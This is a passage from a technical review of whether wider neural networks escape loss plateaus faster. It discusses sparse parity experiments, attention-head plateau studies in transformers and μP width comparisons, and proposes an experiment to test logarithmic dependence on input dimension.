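Most of the results so far assume Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer. Experiments on other data and architectures often find that wider networks do better, which can mean that they reach a lower final loss, reach a given loss in fewer steps, or leave a plateau sooner. Only the time to leave a plateau bears directly on the escape calculations, and only experiments that also vary the input dimension d can test whether that time grows with log d.

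### A lottery with few tickets

In the sparse parity problem, each input consists of d random signs, and the label is the product of k of them. The network must learn which k. No product of fewer than k signs is correlated with the label, so k plays the role of the information exponent.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, trained about 200,000 ReLU networks with one hidden layer on this problem, mostly using fixed training sets of 100 to 1 million examples. Widths ranged from 10 to 100,000, d ranged from 50 to 300, and k was 3 or 4. Every network trained for up to 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and a run counted as a success if its test error fell to 10 per cent. Wider networks succeeded at least as often as narrower ones in every setting, apart from differences within sampling error. They also needed fewer examples and fewer steps.

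Edelman and colleagues explain this as a lottery in which each neuron is a ticket. In one version of the experiment, every neuron starts with two randomly chosen weights set to 1 and the rest set to 0. For d = 200, there are only 19,900 possible starting neurons. If k = 3, three of these have both nonzero weights on relevant coordinates, so a network with 10,000 neurons contains about 1.5 such neurons on average, and a network with 100,000 contains about 15. Each such neuron has an overlap of 0.82 with the direction in which the three relevant coordinates are equal and the others are zero, regardless of d.

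With Gaussian starting weights, the best of 10,000 neurons has an overlap only about 4.3 times the typical one. For d = 200 that is an overlap of 0.3, and it shrinks as d grows. Adding neurons helps much more with the sparse start, because the number of possible neurons grows only as d², while the number of distinct directions on a sphere grows exponentially with d. This advantage depends on the relevant features being individual input coordinates, so rotating the inputs would remove it.

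Edelman and colleagues proved a trade-off between width and data for even k, when each neuron starts with s weights equal to 1 and s is large enough. A width of order (d/s)^k is sufficient with a number of examples of order s^(k−1)d² log d. For k = 4, dividing s by 5 therefore multiplies the sufficient width by 625 and divides the sufficient number of examples by 125.

They also proved a lower bound for gradient descent with noisy gradients. Training can succeed reliably only if the product of the numbers of weights, steps and examples exceeds about half the number of possible parities. For d = 200 and k = 3, this threshold is about 660,000. A network with 1,000 neurons and 300 examples exceeds it in the first step, so the bound does not explain why narrow networks failed in the experiments.

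Width also helped with ordinary dense starting weights, although these failed in the larger dimensions. The growth law for harder saddles allows some benefit from width. With exponent 3, a neuron's escape time is inversely proportional to its starting overlap, so the neuron with the largest overlap among 10,000 escapes in about a quarter of the time a typical one takes.

Part of the saving in steps may come from the learning rate, which Edelman and colleagues tuned for networks with 10,000 neurons and used at every width. The output weights start at a size of about 1/√p and learn at the same rate, so one step changes the output of a wider network more.

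### Parity with fresh examples

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained similar networks on 128 fresh examples per step and found a much smaller benefit. They varied the width from a single neuron to 3 million for k = 3 and d = 30, 40 and 50, with a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 runs per setting. The number of steps levelled off at large widths, whereas a random search with p neurons would succeed about p times sooner than with one. Extra neurons mainly eliminated the slowest runs.

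This fits the theory for dense starting weights. The best-aligned of 3 million random neurons starts with about 5.5 times the typical overlap, so even if it alone determined the escape time, escape would be only about 5.5 times faster than for a typical neuron.

The plateaus also look like slow amplification. In a separate test with a million runs, none finished in far fewer steps than the median, whereas in a random search some would have. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when trained on different examples, but times varied across starting weights. The weights on the relevant coordinates grew steadily while the loss was still flat.

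Barak and colleagues found one exception. Networks with 1,000 neurons and the activation tᵏ had no plateau. Their error fell from the beginning, and faster with more neurons or larger batches. ReLU networks kept their plateaus at every batch size. The kernel regime may explain the exception, since wide enough quadratic networks also have no plateau in that regime.

### Attention heads

A transformer combines the tokens of a sequence through attention heads, each of which learns how much weight to give each token. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) identified the slow learning of these weights as a main cause of plateaus in small transformers. When they intervened on the attention weights, the plateau's length changed substantially.

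Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured how this length depends on both the size of the transformer and the input dimension. Each example is a sequence of T random tokens with d coordinates each, and the label is a fixed linear function of one token. The network has to learn which token matters and what the function is. The number of steps until the loss fell to 20 per cent of its initial value closely followed

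1.03 · d^1.27 · T^0.70 · (number of layers)^0.06 · (number of heads)^0.16.

In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, doubling the input dimension made the plateau 2.4 times as long, while doubling the number of heads, which also widens the network, made it 12 per cent longer. They used the same learning rate at every size, so the 12 per cent may reflect a poorly chosen rate rather than the width. Replacing SGD with Adam had a far larger effect, shortening the plateau by a factor of almost 100 on the hardest versions of the task.

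They also analysed a simplified model with two variables, the attention score of the relevant token and the match between the learned and true linear functions. Each speeds up the growth of the other, as in the two-weight loss. A linear approximation around the starting point gives an escape time of about ½√d·T ln(ε√d·T), where ε is the fraction by which the loss must fall.

The logarithm in this formula seems to come from the approximation. Attention weights depend exponentially on their scores, so growth accelerates more than the linear equations predict. Keeping the exponential and assuming long sequences gives an escape time of about 1.25√d·T, with no logarithm. Zucchet and colleagues' simulations of the simplified model agree, giving a fitted escape time of 1.51 · d^0.49 · T^0.99. Gradient descent pushes on the linear function from the first step, so the model does not have to amplify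 a tiny random overlap, as it would in phase retrieval.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of attention heads in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. In one task, each of 16 output bits is the parity of three out of 16 input bits, and the network learns the outputs abruptly, one after another. Adding heads consistently lowered the loss at the end of training. They suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads are more likely to find it. There are only 560 possible triples of input bits, so extra draws could help here as they do in sparse parity. However, a lower loss after a fixed number of steps does not show whether the network left its plateaus sooner or learned faster afterwards.

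In a second task, the network predicts the next state of a row of cells, where each cell's next state depends on three neighbouring cells. The plateau became longer as the row grew, and with 512 cells no network made progress within 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. They varied the row length and the number of attention heads separately, so the results do not show whether the number of heads changes how the plateau grows with row length.

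They also compared five sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. Larger models learned to complete a repeated sequence earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some smaller models never did. The comparison measures when learning starts, but it does not isolate the effect of width because the larger models also have more layers.

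Two other transformer studies differ on whether size helps. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that larger models converge faster on sequences generated by Markov chains. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) finds no steady gain from width, with the highest average accuracy at width 128. At each of widths 192 and 256, one of the three runs was still no better after 40,000 steps than a predictor that ignores the evidence. Runs escaped from that level within 18,000 steps or not at all, even when training continued to 200,000 steps. With three runs per width, these differences could be due to chance.

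### Loss curves with scaled learning rates

The clearest comparisons across widths use the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that one step changes the features by the same amount at any width. According to *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), the learning rate of the hidden weight matrices must be proportional to 1/width.

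Under these rules, *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that wider networks do better throughout training. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds the same for widths from 128 to 4,096. If a wider network has a lower loss at every step, it reaches any given loss in fewer steps. But the loss curves approach a limit as the width grows, so further widening eventually saves fewer steps.

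Extra width also makes little difference early in training. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) finds that wide networks trained on fresh data have identical loss curves at this stage. The curves continue to match throughout training on CIFAR-5m, a large set of small images, but separate later on ImageNet and in language modelling. A single wide network also outperforms an ensemble of narrower ones, so its later advantage does not come only from averaging out random differences between initializations. These results agree with the escape calculations, in which ten neurons already provide most of the benefit of infinite width. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) finds that the curves approach their infinite-width limit at smaller widths when training changes the features more.

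The best learning rate can still drift with width. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that it drifts more with the optimizer Muon than with Adam, enough to worsen the results of wide networks in one experiment. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) finds that a newer version of the rules keeps the best rate roughly constant for a combination of Muon and AdamW.

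*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) shows a related regularity, in which the loss curves of models of different sizes coincide when the loss and the computation are each rescaled by their final values. Larger models train with more computation in this comparison, so the match is weaker evidence about width and does not mean that they start learning sooner.

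### An experiment that would test the logarithm

The μP comparisons keep the data fixed, so they cannot test the dependence on d. The two parity studies and Zucchet and colleagues' transformer study vary both width and input dimension, but on tasks where theory or measurement gives a power of d rather than a logarithm. Testing for logarithmic dependence requires a wide range of dimensions and a target with information exponent 2, such as parity with k = 2. Barak and colleagues included that target in a broader set of runs, but only for d = 10, 20 and 30, over which ln d rises from 2.3 to 3.4.

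A better test would train networks on fresh examples of phase retrieval and two-bit parity, with d from 100 to 100,000 and dense random starting weights. It would tune the learning rate separately for each combination of width and dimension, and count the examples needed for the loss to fall by 10 per cent. For phase retrieval without label noise, Arnaboldi and colleagues' formula predicts the following numbers of examples per input dimension.

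| Neurons | d = 100 | d = 1,000 | d = 10,000 | d = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

If the logarithm holds, each tenfold increase in d adds nearly the same amount to the number within a row. Under a power law, each increase would multiply the number by a constant factor. If width removed the logarithm, the numbers for wide networks would level off. The largest run in the table needs about 2 × 10¹³ operations, which a single graphics processor can easily handle. Repeating the experiment with ReLU networks, Adam and all weights trained would test whether the pattern holds under more ordinary conditions. Including widths above d would test the range where the formula is least reliable.

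Training on ordinary data sets may not show the logarithm. Rawal and DeWeese's measurements of Γ imply that the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 correlate linearly with the images, so the gradient moves the network steadily from the start.
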